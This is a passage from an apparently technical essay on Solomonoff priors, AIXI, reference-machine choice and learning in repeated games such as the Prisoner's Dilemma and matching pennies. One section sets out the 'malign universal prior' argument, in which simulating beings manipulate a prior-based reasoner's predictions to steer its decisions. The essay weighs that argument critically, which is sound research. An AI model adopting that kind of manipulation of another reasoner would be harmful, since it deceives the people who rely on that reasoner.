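Binary lambda calculus, devised by the computer scientist John Tromp, is another very small language. It encodes the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function, with only three kinds of symbol: 00 begins a function of one input, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s followed by a 0 refers back to an input. Some arbitrariness remains even in a language this small. The function that takes two inputs and returns the second is 000010, which has 6 bits. The function that returns the first is 0000110, which has 7, because references to more distant inputs are longer. If the first input stands for "cooperate" and the second for "defect", defection starts out with twice the weight, and swapping the labels reverses this. Two small languages can also give the same policy very different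 weights. If the interpreter for one takes 200 bits in the other, the theorem allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60.

Hutter has instead proposed a condition on compilers, which Leike and Hutter describe as requiring the machine to have a short compiler on some reference machine. They add that one could also require the reverse. The condition limits how much the choice of machine can favour a particular type. If the compiler is 30 bits long, a type with a 1-bit program on the new machine has a program of at most 31 bits on the reference machine, so a type that encodes a million random bits can't have a 1-bit program.

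Requiring short compilers in both directions between reference machines still allows a machine to favour a type that already has a fairly short program. The machine that favours the turncoat easily meets this condition, since its compiler only has to describe the turncoat and the rule about the first bit, and the compiler in the other direction is the single bit 1. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the condition just pushes the choice of reference machine back a step. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly needed a "reasonable" language for goals and could not say exactly what that was.

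### A random walk among machines

Müller tried to identify natural machines by how they imitate one another. He noticed that the rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. If unnatural machines are in general hard to imitate, one could measure how natural a machine is by how often others end up imitating it.

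To make this precise, he feeds random bits to a universal machine one at a time. After each bit, the machine treats the remaining input exactly as some machine would treat a complete program, and the walk moves to that machine. The walk visits only universal machines, and when both values of the next bit lead to one, it takes each with probability 1/2. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to fixed positive values that add up to 1 (a stationary distribution), these shares could be used as weights to average the machines' universal priors. The result would be a single prior that depended on no particular machine.

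Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs an endless series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M₁ cuts its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. A block of zeros sends it back to an ordinary universal machine, and any other block moves it on to the next machine in the series. The chance that the i-th block contains only zeros is 2^(−i), so the chance of never going back is

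(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that starts at M₁ has about a 29 per cent chance of never returning. Since every universal machine can reach every other, the walk eventually leaves each machine for good, and each machine's long-run share is zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

He also gives a more general reason. If every machine's outputs are renamed in the same computable way, such as by swapping 0 and 1, the machines imitate one another exactly as before, so the walk's transition probabilities don't change. If the walk had a stationary distribution, a string and its renamed version would therefore need the same probability. But renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings can have the same probability only if it is zero.

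Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, a particular bit string resets every machine in the set to one fixed universal machine. The distribution depends on the string and on that machine, and renaming all the outputs gives another set that is no less natural.

In the repeated game, the renaming that swaps "cooperate" and "defect" turns tit-for-tat into an agent that defects first and then does the opposite of the observer's last move. A method that doesn't use the meaning of the outputs must treat the two policies alike. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail for this reason. His theorems prove this only for his own construction, and he argues informally that it extends to all others. The informal argument is persuasive against any method based only on how machines imitate one another. It doesn't apply to someone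 who prefers one coding because of what the outputs mean, but that preference relies on knowledge about the world.

### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg argues that the universal prior's preference for short programs does not explain why it provably predicts well. This challenges a claim advocates often make, that the prior mathematically vindicates Occam's razor. The proof that a universal prior learns every computable pattern relies on dominance, which requires only that each hypothesis have positive weight, regardless of program length.

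He also argues that the link between short programs and high probability depends on how one writes the prior. In the standard construction, short programs are more probable because the input is a series of fair coin flips. A representation theorem shows that if many other computable sources of random bits replaced the coin flips, the set of priors obtained from all suitable machines would be exactly the same.

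Suppose the bits come from a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. In the running example, always defect (001) then has nine times the weight of always cooperate (000), although their codes are equally long. Grim trigger (010110) has 81 per cent of the weight of the fair coin (0100), although its code is two bits longer. So a prior that favours short programs under one description need not do so under another. Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (2018), likewise finds that the suggested justification of Occam's razor does not work.

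Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must give tiny weights to nearly all long programs, because only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight above one in a million. A defender could argue that every such prior therefore favours simplicity in the long run. But this holds whichever few hypotheses the prior favours, so it gives no reason to rank tit-for-tat above a particular rival. Saying that one of two hypotheses is simpler requires first choosing a way to measure length, and Sterkenburg notes that every predictor favours short descriptions under some such measure.

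### The machine as prior knowledge

According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a presentation of the theory behind AIXI, Solomonoff's prior solves the old problem of how to choose prior probabilities, which subjectivists had left open. Subjectivists think rationality requires coherent probabilities and proper updating but does not dictate the starting probabilities. They can easily reply that Solomonoff's prior depends on the reference machine, so the problem of choosing a prior has only become the problem of choosing a machine. That choice expresses what the observer believes before seeing the evidence, and no neutral choice exists.

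On this view, an observer should choose the machine with some care. If 40 per cent of the players in a population play tit-for-tat, the ideal code for tit-for-tat is log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3, bits long. A machine that needs 15 bits for it would be a poor choice, because that length corresponds to a much rarer strategy. The subjectivist can give this reason without any theory of natural machines.

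The observer can also keep the same machine and rely on earlier experience. Suppose it has already played a hundred strangers, 40 of whom used tit-for-tat. Hypotheses that make tit-for-tat common in the whole population gain weight. When the next stranger arrives, tit-for-tat effectively takes 1 or 2 bits on either machine, because the longer code already had its effect as worse predictions during the earlier games. This may explain why the constant seems harmless to people with a lot of past experience.

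Experience of this kind helps only if the new stranger resembles the old ones in the relevant way, and a gruesome machine could favour the hypothesis that the next player belongs to a new population. Still, the subjectivist reading seems better for an observer of unknown agents, because the weights are supposed to express how likely the observer is to meet each type. That likelihood depends on who designs, trains or breeds agents, and there is no general reason for it to match the length of a program in a language chosen on other grounds. On this reading, the observer can no longer call its conclusions objective, or claim that mathematics refutes someone who uses a gruesome machine. Sterkenburg draws a similar lesson for machine learning, where he thinks examining the assumptions that a method must contain is more useful than trying to approximate a universal method.

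### Hypotheses that contain reasoners

The turncoat was a serious hypothesis only because the machine was rigged. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that something like it may have substantial weight even on an ordinary machine. The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* expands on his argument and gives it its current name.

A universal prior covers all programs, including those that simulate entire universes. Some of these universes have simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere makes important decisions with a universal prior. To influence those decisions, they could make part of their own universe reproduce that person's observations exactly, up to an important moment, and then continue in whatever way served their purposes. A program that simulates their universe and outputs that part fits all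 the evidence so far, so the universal prior gives it weight, and the beings have chosen what it predicts about the important moment.

The weight of the rival hypothesis relative to the honest one depends on how long each takes to specify. The honest hypothesis has to specify the laws of the observer's universe, its starting conditions and the observer's place in it. The rival has to specify the other universe's laws and starting conditions, and the simulation's place in it. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a version of the argument by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws and the other civilisation runs a trillion simulations. Dai argues that each simulation would have about the same weight as the honest hypothesis, so together they would overwhelm it. A trillion is about 2^40, so even if each simulation took 30 more bits to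 specify than the honest hypothesis, together they would still outweigh it by about 900 to 1.

All the quantities in this comparison are program lengths, so the result depends on the machine. On a machine whose 1-bit program produces the observer's universe as seen from the observer's position, the honest hypothesis has a weight of 1/2, and no number of simulations can outweigh it. On a machine that has the laws of the other universe as a basic command, the rival hypothesis gains weight. A difference of a few dozen bits could decide the result, and the constants in the invariance theorem can easily be larger than that. The argument can therefore show at most that universal priors based on some machines are malign, possibly including the machines that people find natural.

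Wyeth lists many other conditions the rival must satisfy. Its universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life without a direct instruction to do so. That life should appear fairly early, because a program that points to a very late moment needs more bits. The life must also have a great deal of computing power and care very much about influencing other mathematically possible universes, though Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. If several civilisations try this, they may have to coordinate without being able to communicate. The observer's universe must also be computable, and preferably simple.

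A related dispute concerns what the simulators would need to know. One contributor to the discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* notes that the argument requires a gap between the power needed to use the universal prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control its predictions. The contributor accepts that such a gap may be possible and would find it very interesting. The reply is that such gaps are common, because there are usually several algorithms for the same problem, with very different efficiency.

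The rival also loses weight over time, because each important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypotheses that predicted interference then. A hypothesis has to specify when the interference happens, and few moments have short descriptions (fewer than 1,024 have descriptions under 10 bits). Wyeth infers that the observer would eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. But the complexity of a moment grows very slowly with time, so the worry could last for many years. Dai thinks it might last even longer, because the simulators could keep starting new simulations from a copy that nobody has interfered with.

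Wyeth used to reject the whole argument because he reasoned that if the universal prior gave simulators serious weight, everyone else should too, and there would be no attack to worry about. He changed his mind because real observers know that whoever is making the predictions is a physical part of the world they describe, and the prior doesn't include this knowledge. Under the prior, the observations could equally well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a thinking being on a planet. The simulators' hypothesis doesn't need most of these bits, because simulators only care about beings who make decisions.

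On the subjectivist view, this looks like a defect in the choice of machine. An observer who knows it is a physical system could use a machine whose programs describe a world from the standpoint of a reasoner inside it. Both hypotheses would then get the same discount, and the simulators would lose that advantage. Wyeth doesn't propose this remedy. He concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. He adds that nobody could run the full prior, and that the argument may or may not apply to approximations.

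The danger is also much smaller when the true hypothesis is short. Suppose the agent plays tit-for-tat, which takes 5 bits to describe, while a universe containing simulators takes at least 200. Even with a trillion simulations, the odds for tit-for-tat would be about 2^155 to 1. The argument is strong only for agents whose shortest description is very long, as a human's may well be.

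## Acting on the beliefs, and errors that are never corrected

If an observer only predicts, a poor choice of reference machine causes a limited number of mistakes, because the evidence eventually corrects the weights. An observer who also acts may never get that evidence, because its own moves determine which of the agent's reactions it sees. For example, an observer that never defects will never learn how the agent responds to defection.

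### From prediction to choice

The observer can treat the agent as an environment that takes in moves and returns responses and rewards. The observer tries to maximize total reward, but usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ, a reward k rounds from now counts γ^k times as much as one received now. If γ = 0.9, earning 3 points in every round is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30.

The most that the observer can expect after history h, if it plans perfectly, is

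V(h) = the maximum over moves a of the sum over responses e of ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + γ · V(hae) ]

Here ξ(e | h, a) is the mixture's probability of response e, r is the reward that comes with e, and hae is the history extended by one round. The observer chooses the move that achieves the maximum. If ξ is a universal mixture over all computable environments, the agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000.

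This formula already accounts for the value of information, because the probabilities for later rounds are the ones the observer would hold after seeing the earlier responses. AIXI therefore experiments whenever it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later than it gives up by experimenting. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the weights of AIXI's own prior. However, other agents may do better in a particular environment, including the one AIXI is in.

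### A test defection

Suppose the observer and the agent have both cooperated for many rounds. Always defect has zero weight and the fair coin has almost none. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger predicted every move, so their weights will stay in the original ratio of 8:2:1 as long as the observer cooperates. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a Bayesian player that considers these three types and always defect. That player also couldn't tell the three apart while it kept cooperating.

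A defection would distinguish the types. If the agent always cooperates, the observer can keep defecting and earn 5 points a round, which is worth 50. Against tit-for-tat, it should defect once, accept one round of retaliation, then cooperate, which is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, so the observer's best response from then on is to keep defecting. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) likewise derives that the best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger itself.

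| Type | Keep cooperating | Defect now, then play the best reply | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 29.3 | −0.7 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | −16 |

With weights 8:2:1, the average gain is (160 − 1.4 − 16)/11, or about 13 points. This is slightly too high, because the observer must choose its next move before it sees how the agent reacts. The best plan under that constraint gains about 12.5 points, so the observer should run the test.

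Now suppose another reference machine gives grim trigger the one-bit code 1. That code is available because all five original codes begin with 0, so the other types can keep theirs. The weights of the three types are now 8:2:32, and the average gain is (160 − 1.4 − 512)/42, or about −8.4 points (−9.1 with the same correction). The observer never defects, so it never sees anything that could change these weights. If the agent in fact always cooperates, the observer earns 3 points a round instead of the 5 it could have had. After a thousand rounds it has missed 2,000 points and still considers grim trigger four times as likely as the agent's true type.

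The test would still be worthwhile if grim trigger had a three-bit code, but not if it had a two-bit code. The prior remains important when the observer is patient. As γ approaches 1, the possible gain against always cooperate and the possible loss against grim trigger both approach 2/(1 − γ), so a very patient observer tests only if it gives always cooperate more weight than grim trigger. An observer with γ below 1/2 defects whatever weights it gives them, because 5 points now outweigh any later punishment from grim trigger.

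The convergence results for universal mixtures do not cover "off-path behaviour", game theorists' term for what a player would do after histories that do not occur. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for policies it does not follow may stay wrong.

### Two priors that prevent learning

The one-bit code for grim trigger is a mild case. Leike and Hutter construct universal priors that distort AIXI's behaviour much more severely.

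The indifference prior makes every policy look equally good to an AIXI that cares only about the first m rounds. It uses a reference machine modified to read m extra bits before each program, one for each round. If a round's bit is 0, the machine passes AIXI's move on to the program, and if it is 1, the machine passes on the other of the two possible moves. All strings of extra bits have equal weight, so whatever AIXI does, the program is equally likely to receive any sequence of moves. The predicted responses and rewards are therefore the same for every plan. AIXI can't learn from experience which plan is better, because the bit for the next round is independent of all the earlier ones.

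In the repeated game, an observer with this prior who already knew the payoff table would defect in every round, even against tit-for-tat. It would expect its moves to have no effect on the agent's later ones, so it would consider only the immediate advantage of defecting.

The dogmatic prior holds AIXI to a policy π that someone else has chosen, which can be any computable policy. Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and values are weighted averages of future rewards. The proof has three steps:

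1. Construct an environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal mixture ξ predicts while AIXI follows π, and pays zero for ever once AIXI deviates.
2. Give this environment weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2, where ε is a small number. The result is still a universal mixture. Since the two components make the same predictions along π, their ratio stays at 1 to ε while AIXI follows π.
3. Compare the options. A deviation earns nothing unless ξ is right, which has probability ε/(1 + ε), so its value is below ε. If ξ values following π at more than ε, the move that π prescribes is the only optimal one.

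With ε = 0.01, AIXI follows π as long as π's expected future reward is more than a hundredth of the maximum. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI will stick to π and earn 1/3 per bit on average, although random guesses would earn 1/2. The threat doesn't affect AIXI's choices if AIXI counts only the current round's reward.

Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural, but compiler length is a weak reason to exclude the dogmatic one. It can imitate the ordinary machine with log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the compiler mainly has to describe π, ε and the ordinary machine, so it is short if these are simple. The machine behind the indifference prior needs m extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, so a rule requiring short compilers would exclude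 that machine for long games.

### Pareto optimality and intelligence scores

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on AIXI's prior, but it gives no grounds for criticising a dogmatic AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter later showed that every other policy is too, if the class of environments contains all computable ones.

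The proof shows that no policy B can dominate a policy A, by constructing a computable environment in which B does worse. The construction starts from the first history at which A and B choose different actions and B has the higher value. The environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 for ever if it receives A's action and reward 0 for ever otherwise.

The same argument works in the repeated game, where the ally is another type of agent. The ally reproduces its moves until the round where the two policies differ, and cooperates in that round. From then on, it always cooperates if the observer made the policy's move and always defects if the observer made the challenger's. With γ = 0.9, the policy earns at least 30 from the round where they differ, and the challenger earns at most 14. So even a foolish policy does better than its challenger against some possible agent.

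The remaining standard is the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which is a policy's average reward across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum under another universal prior, and any computable policy scores close to the maximum under some prior. We therefore can't use the measure to show that one prior is better than another without first choosing a prior for the measure.

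### Why no invariance theorem protects action

For a predictor, the invariance theorem limits the harm from a bad choice of machine, because a hypothesis with too much weight loses weight whenever it predicts badly. But an observer who acts can avoid every situation in which that hypothesis would be wrong. In the example, shortening grim trigger's code by five bits adds only a few bits to a predictor's total log loss, but it can make the acting observer lose 2 points a round forever.

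Trouble can also arise without a contrived machine. According to Meulemans and colleagues, AIXI was once thought likely to eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this with what he called the "good enough effect", in which a Bayesian agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

In Leike's version of the proof, the agent can earn 1/2 in each step or explore, which earns nothing for a while. If it explored forever, it would correctly come to expect almost nothing from each long exploration while knowing that it could earn 1/2 per step by staying put, so it must stop exploring at some point. Another computable environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards exploration leads to a reward of 1 in every step. In that environment, the agent keeps earning 1/2 and never discovers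 the higher reward. An agent that punishes defection for a thousand rounds and then tolerates it forever could cause the same error in the repeated game.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, found a related failure in simulations. They replaced the universal class with a small one, in which the opponent's next move depends only on the previous round, and let a Bayesian agent plan up to eight rounds ahead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent quickly learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat. It also learned to cooperate with a variant that opens with defection and cooperates only after the agent has cooperated twice in a row, but not with a variant that requires three times.

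The planner can find that three cooperative moves might increase its total reward only if it evaluates a sequence of responses to which it assigns low probability, and plans far enough past that sequence to include the later rewards. The computation grows exponentially with planning depth. Poland and Hutter's other learner, which sometimes follows a randomly chosen strategy for several rounds, did learn to cooperate with this opponent, but took far longer.

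### Ways to make the observer explore

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, replaces the average over hypotheses with a random draw. The observer picks one hypothesis, with probability equal to its current weight, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before updating its weights and drawing again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses an effective horizon as the time between draws, which is long enough to include nearly all of the discounted future. With γ = 0.9, 29 rounds include just over 95 per cent of it.

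Even with weights 8:2:32, the observer draws "always cooperate" 19 per cent of the time, and it defects whenever it does. The weights don't change while the observer cooperates, so it has an 88 per cent chance of defecting at least once within ten draws. If the agent does always cooperate, it will still cooperate after the defection, which eliminates both tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

More generally, Leike explains the method by comparing the value each hypothesis predicts with the value attainable in the true environment. If a hypothesis predicts too much, it loses weight when the observer acts on it and earns less than predicted. One that predicts too little may go uncorrected as long as the observer acts on it, as grim trigger does here, but it loses weight when the observer draws a better hypothesis and earns more than the first one predicted was possible. Leike and colleagues prove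 that the expected gap between the observer's value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment in the class. The gap itself need not tend to zero with probability 1, because the observer may keep making experiments that reduce its reward, though ever less often.

Thompson sampling can lose many points in the meantime. If the agent plays tit-for-tat and the observer draws the hypothesis that it always cooperates, the observer defects for 29 rounds without reconsidering and earns 33 points instead of the 87 it would have earned by cooperating. Leike and colleagues give another example, a slot machine where one lever always pays 1 − ε, one of n others pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. An observer who maximises expected reward keeps pulling the safe lever if ε is small enough, while Thompson sampling tries about half of the others before finding the one that pays 1. With 100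 other levers, ε = 0.01 and 100 pulls, the safe lever earns 1 point less in total than the best lever would, and Thompson sampling earns about 50 less.

The prior still affects how soon the observer explores. A universal class can include the mixture ξ as a hypothesis, and the prior can give ξ a weight close to 1. An observer using Thompson sampling will then usually draw ξ and act as AIXI would.

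A more direct remedy is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable hypothesis that the observer still considers plausible. In the example, the most favourable hypothesis is that the agent always cooperates, so the observer tests the agent at once, even if grim trigger has a one-bit code. Poland and Hutter similarly let their Bayesian agent imagine a payoff far above any real one until it had seen all the payoffs. In a universal class, however, there is always another favourable hypothesis, such as that the agent will start tolerating defection next month, so the observer needs a rule for which ones to take seriously.

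A third approach rewards information as well as points. At weights 8:2:32, the observer learns nothing about the three types from another round of cooperation, but gains about 0.7 bits of information on average from a defection. At 8:2:1 the gain from a defection is about 0.8 bits, so an information-seeking observer would want to test on either machine. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, adds periods of information-seeking to an otherwise Bayesian policy. Its average shortfall tends to zero if its effective horizon doesn't grow too fast. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must sometimes take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

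Simple random moves can also be enough. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts its own future rewards instead of modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random a fixed fraction of the time. If its hypotheses include the true distribution of those rewards, one can choose settings that, with probability 1, eventually keep it within any given distance of the best possible value. The paper also cites an earlier theorem that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a distance below 1/4 in every environment.

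### Agents that do not forgive

All these methods assume that the observer can recover from a failed experiment, but against grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good. An observer that picks its move by a fair coin flip in 1 per cent of rounds will defect at random about once every 200 rounds. Thompson sampling will also set off grim trigger eventually if the hypothesis "always cooperate" keeps any fixed positive weight, because the observer will at some point sample that hypothesis and defect.

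This is hardly a failure by the standard of the optimality theorems, which compare the observer with the best it could do from its current position. Once grim trigger has started defecting, the best reply is to defect, and the observer soon learns to do so. It is then close to optimal, earning 1 point a round. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that meets their standard has no incentive to avoid traps, and must even explore them all in case one contains something valuable.

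Regret measures the loss better because it compares the observer with someone who knew the environment from the start. Leike and colleagues show that regret per round tends to zero under Thompson sampling if the discounting is suitable and the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if switching to the best policy recovers nearly all of the value, even after a long series of bad moves. An environment with an opponent who plays grim trigger is not recoverable.

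No method can remove the problem entirely. Suppose that one agent plays grim trigger, while another cooperates for ever after an opening defection and defects for ever after an opening cooperation. The observer must make its first move without knowing which agent it faces. Either move permanently loses the cooperation of one of them, whatever the observer learns later. Poland and Hutter describe a similar environment, which punishes any change of action for ever. They respond by changing the standard, comparing the learner with what an expert could achieve from the learner's current situation. This makes a guarantee possible, but it no longer counts the original mistake.

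Misreading a test can also lead to lasting losses. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* describes a strategy called Prober, which opens with a defection and defects for the rest of the game if its opponent retaliates. Against tit-for-tat, this leads to permanent mutual defection, even though one cooperative move would have restored cooperation. Retaliation shows that the opponent responds to defection, but the observer has to cooperate again to find out whether the opponent forgives.

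*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of test scenarios for interacting learning agents, includes two unforgiving partners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One defects permanently after the player's first defection, and the other after the second. Defecting once against the more tolerant partner would benefit the player, but the player can't tell in advance which partner it has. *Melting Pot 2.0* therefore recommends cooperating.

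With the payoffs and discount factor used here, one defection gains 2 points against the tolerant partner and loses 16 against the other. Defecting raises the expected score only if the tolerant partner is more than eight times as likely as the other. The observer can't learn these odds by cooperating, and defecting to test them risks the 16-point loss. It would need other evidence, such as how the agent has treated someone else who defected.

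## When the other agent is modelling you in return

An agent that adapts to the observer still has a policy, so in principle the observer can infer it with Bayes' rule like any other. Inference becomes difficult when the agent also keeps a list of hypotheses, updates them and plays the best reply. Each then chooses its policy based on its beliefs about the other, and each one's method works only if the other's policy is on its list.

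### Two observers with the same list

Suppose two observers play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each considers only the five types from the running example, with their original weights and no mistakes, and discounts by γ = 0.9. Both defect first, because always cooperate, always defect and the fair coin have 20/23 of the weight, and defecting is the best reply to all three. Each observer expects about 29.0 points if it defects first, and at most 28.7 if it cooperates first.

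The two opening defections rule out every type that starts by cooperating. "Always defect" is now four times as likely as the coin, and the best reply to both is to defect, so the two observers defect for ever. Each earns a total of 10 points, predicts the other's moves correctly and grows ever more certain that it has met "always defect".

Both are wrong. If one of them had played tit-for-tat from the start, the other would have worked this out and cooperated from round 6, and the tit-for-tat player would have earned about 26 points. Neither observer's real policy is on the other's list. The predictions are accurate only because each policy happens to make the same moves as a listed one in the history that occurs.

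### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, imagine that the mismatcher has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds and is due to show tails. The matcher expects tails and so shows tails. But a mismatcher who predicts well will foresee this and show heads, and a matcher who foresees that will show heads too.

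If each player runs the other's program to find out what it will do, neither ever moves, because the matcher's program simulates the mismatcher's program simulating the matcher's, without end. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

A universal prior doesn't avoid the problem. If the matcher uses a universal mixture over computable policies to predict the opponent, and in each round shows the side to which the mixture assigns higher probability, the matcher's own policy cannot be computable. If it were, some program, say 40 bits long, could compute the matcher's move and show the other side. The mixture would include that program, so by the earlier limit on wrong guesses, the matcher could guess wrong against it at most 40 times. But the matcher would guess wrong in every round, which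 is a contradiction by round 41. The same argument applies to the mismatcher, so if both players predict this way, each is outside the other's hypothesis class. The earlier, seemingly contrived agent that always makes the move its observer considers less likely is simply a mismatcher who plays well.

Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996) gives a version that covers every forecasting method, Bayesian or not. The opponent plays left whenever the method gives "left" a probability of 1/2 or less, and plays right otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least 1/2 in every round.

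Adding the matcher's policy to the list doesn't help by itself, because the best reply to a prior over the longer list may be missing from that list too. The two observers need a class of policies that contains the best replies to priors over that same class. Finding a reasonably large class of this kind is called the grain of truth problem. A grain of truth is a positive prior probability on what the other players actually do.

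### What a grain of truth would buy

The term "grain of truth" comes from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way. The theorem concerns players in an infinitely repeated game who discount the future, observe every move, know their own payoffs and choose a best reply to their beliefs about the others. If those beliefs contain a grain of truth, then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, play from some time on closely resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

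The players need not know each other's payoffs or assume that anyone else is rational. A grain of truth implies absolute continuity, so their predictions become accurate through the merging of opinions described earlier. A best reply to nearly accurate beliefs about the course of play is then nearly as good as a best reply to the truth, although the players may still be wrong about histories that never occur.

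As in the previous section, those beliefs can stay wrong forever. If two players each wrongly believe that the other plays grim trigger, and both cooperate to avoid punishment, they make the same moves as two grim trigger players in equilibrium.

Reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, and so is permanent cooperation between two sufficiently patient players using grim trigger strategies.

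### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer give an example of a class that contains its own best replies. For each round t, the class includes a policy g(t) that cooperates until round t and defects from then on, but switches to permanent defection earlier if the other player defects. The class also includes the ordinary grim trigger, which never defects first. Every player holds some prior over this class.

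Once anyone has defected, every policy in the class defects for ever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, the only decision is when to defect first. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the observer is sure the agent will cooperate this round. The observer thinks the agent will defect next round with probability q, and otherwise will never defect first. Defecting now is worth 5 + 9 = 14 points. Cooperating is worth 30 if the agent never defects first and 3 + 0 + 8.1 = 11.1 if it defects next round. The observer should cooperate as long as q is below about 85 per cent.

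Whatever the prior, the best reply is therefore to cooperate up to some round and defect afterwards, punishing any earlier defection. This policy is already in the class. Two players who follow such policies either cooperate for ever or eventually defect for ever.

However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit-for-tat is added, the class no longer contains all the best responses it needs. An observer who thinks it may face tit-for-tat has reason to cooperate again after a defection, and no policy in the original class does that. Adding a policy that does changes how the other player should respond, which may require adding yet another policy.

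Two extreme solutions to the problem are no use for learning. A class containing only the policies of one Nash equilibrium meets the condition, but then the players already know what everyone will do. The class of all policies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive weight.

### Nachbar's conflict between prediction and optimisation

Nachbar asks whether a sensible general rule could pick out a class of policies that works. He calls the policies in such a class conventional and supposes that players slightly prefer them, so a player uses one whenever it is a best reply. For Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to apply, players must learn to predict any conventional opponent, and each player must have a conventional best reply.

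He then requires the rule to be neutral, meaning that it doesn't smuggle in an equilibrium. In outline, a neutral rule:

- ignores the payoffs;
- treats players and actions symmetrically;
- keeps a policy's trivial variants, such as the same policy with two actions swapped;
- doesn't shrink the class when a player gets more actions;
- includes, for every conventional policy that randomises, a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising policy gives positive probability.

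His theorem covers discounted games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. If the players are impatient enough, no neutral class and no beliefs allow both prediction and optimisation. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, this holds however patient the players are.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose that a deterministic policy s is conventional for the matcher and is a best reply to its beliefs. By neutrality, the policy that always shows the opposite of s's next move is conventional for the mismatcher, and s loses every round against it. If the matcher could learn to predict this opponent while playing s, it would expect to lose and would switch policies, so s would not have been a best reply. The matcher therefore cannot learn to predict this opponent while playing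 s, even though the opponent's policy is conventional.

Randomising doesn't help the matcher. If a randomising policy is a best reply, it randomises only between actions the player values equally, so every deterministic policy that picks one of those actions after each history is also a best reply. Neutrality makes at least one of these deterministic policies conventional, and the argument then applies to that policy.

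Classes defined by a limit on complexity are neutral. Nachbar's examples include policies without memory, policies that remember only the last few rounds, and policies that a finite program can carry out. The theorem therefore rules out the class of computable policies, however the policies are weighted. The theorem doesn't rule out the grim-trigger class, because defection is dominant in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and because the class isn't neutral, since it leaves out trivial variants of its own members.

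### Foster and Young's uncertain payoffs

Foster and Young drop all restrictions on beliefs and assume less about the players, who need not be Bayesian. They make the payoffs uncertain instead. In their illustration, the winner at matching pennies gets an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fell, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

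Accurate prediction in this game requires at least one player to randomise, because if both choose a side for certain and both foresee it, one of them will want to change. But a rational player randomises only when both sides are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose the history so far leads the mismatcher to expect heads with probability 0.127. It is then indifferent only if

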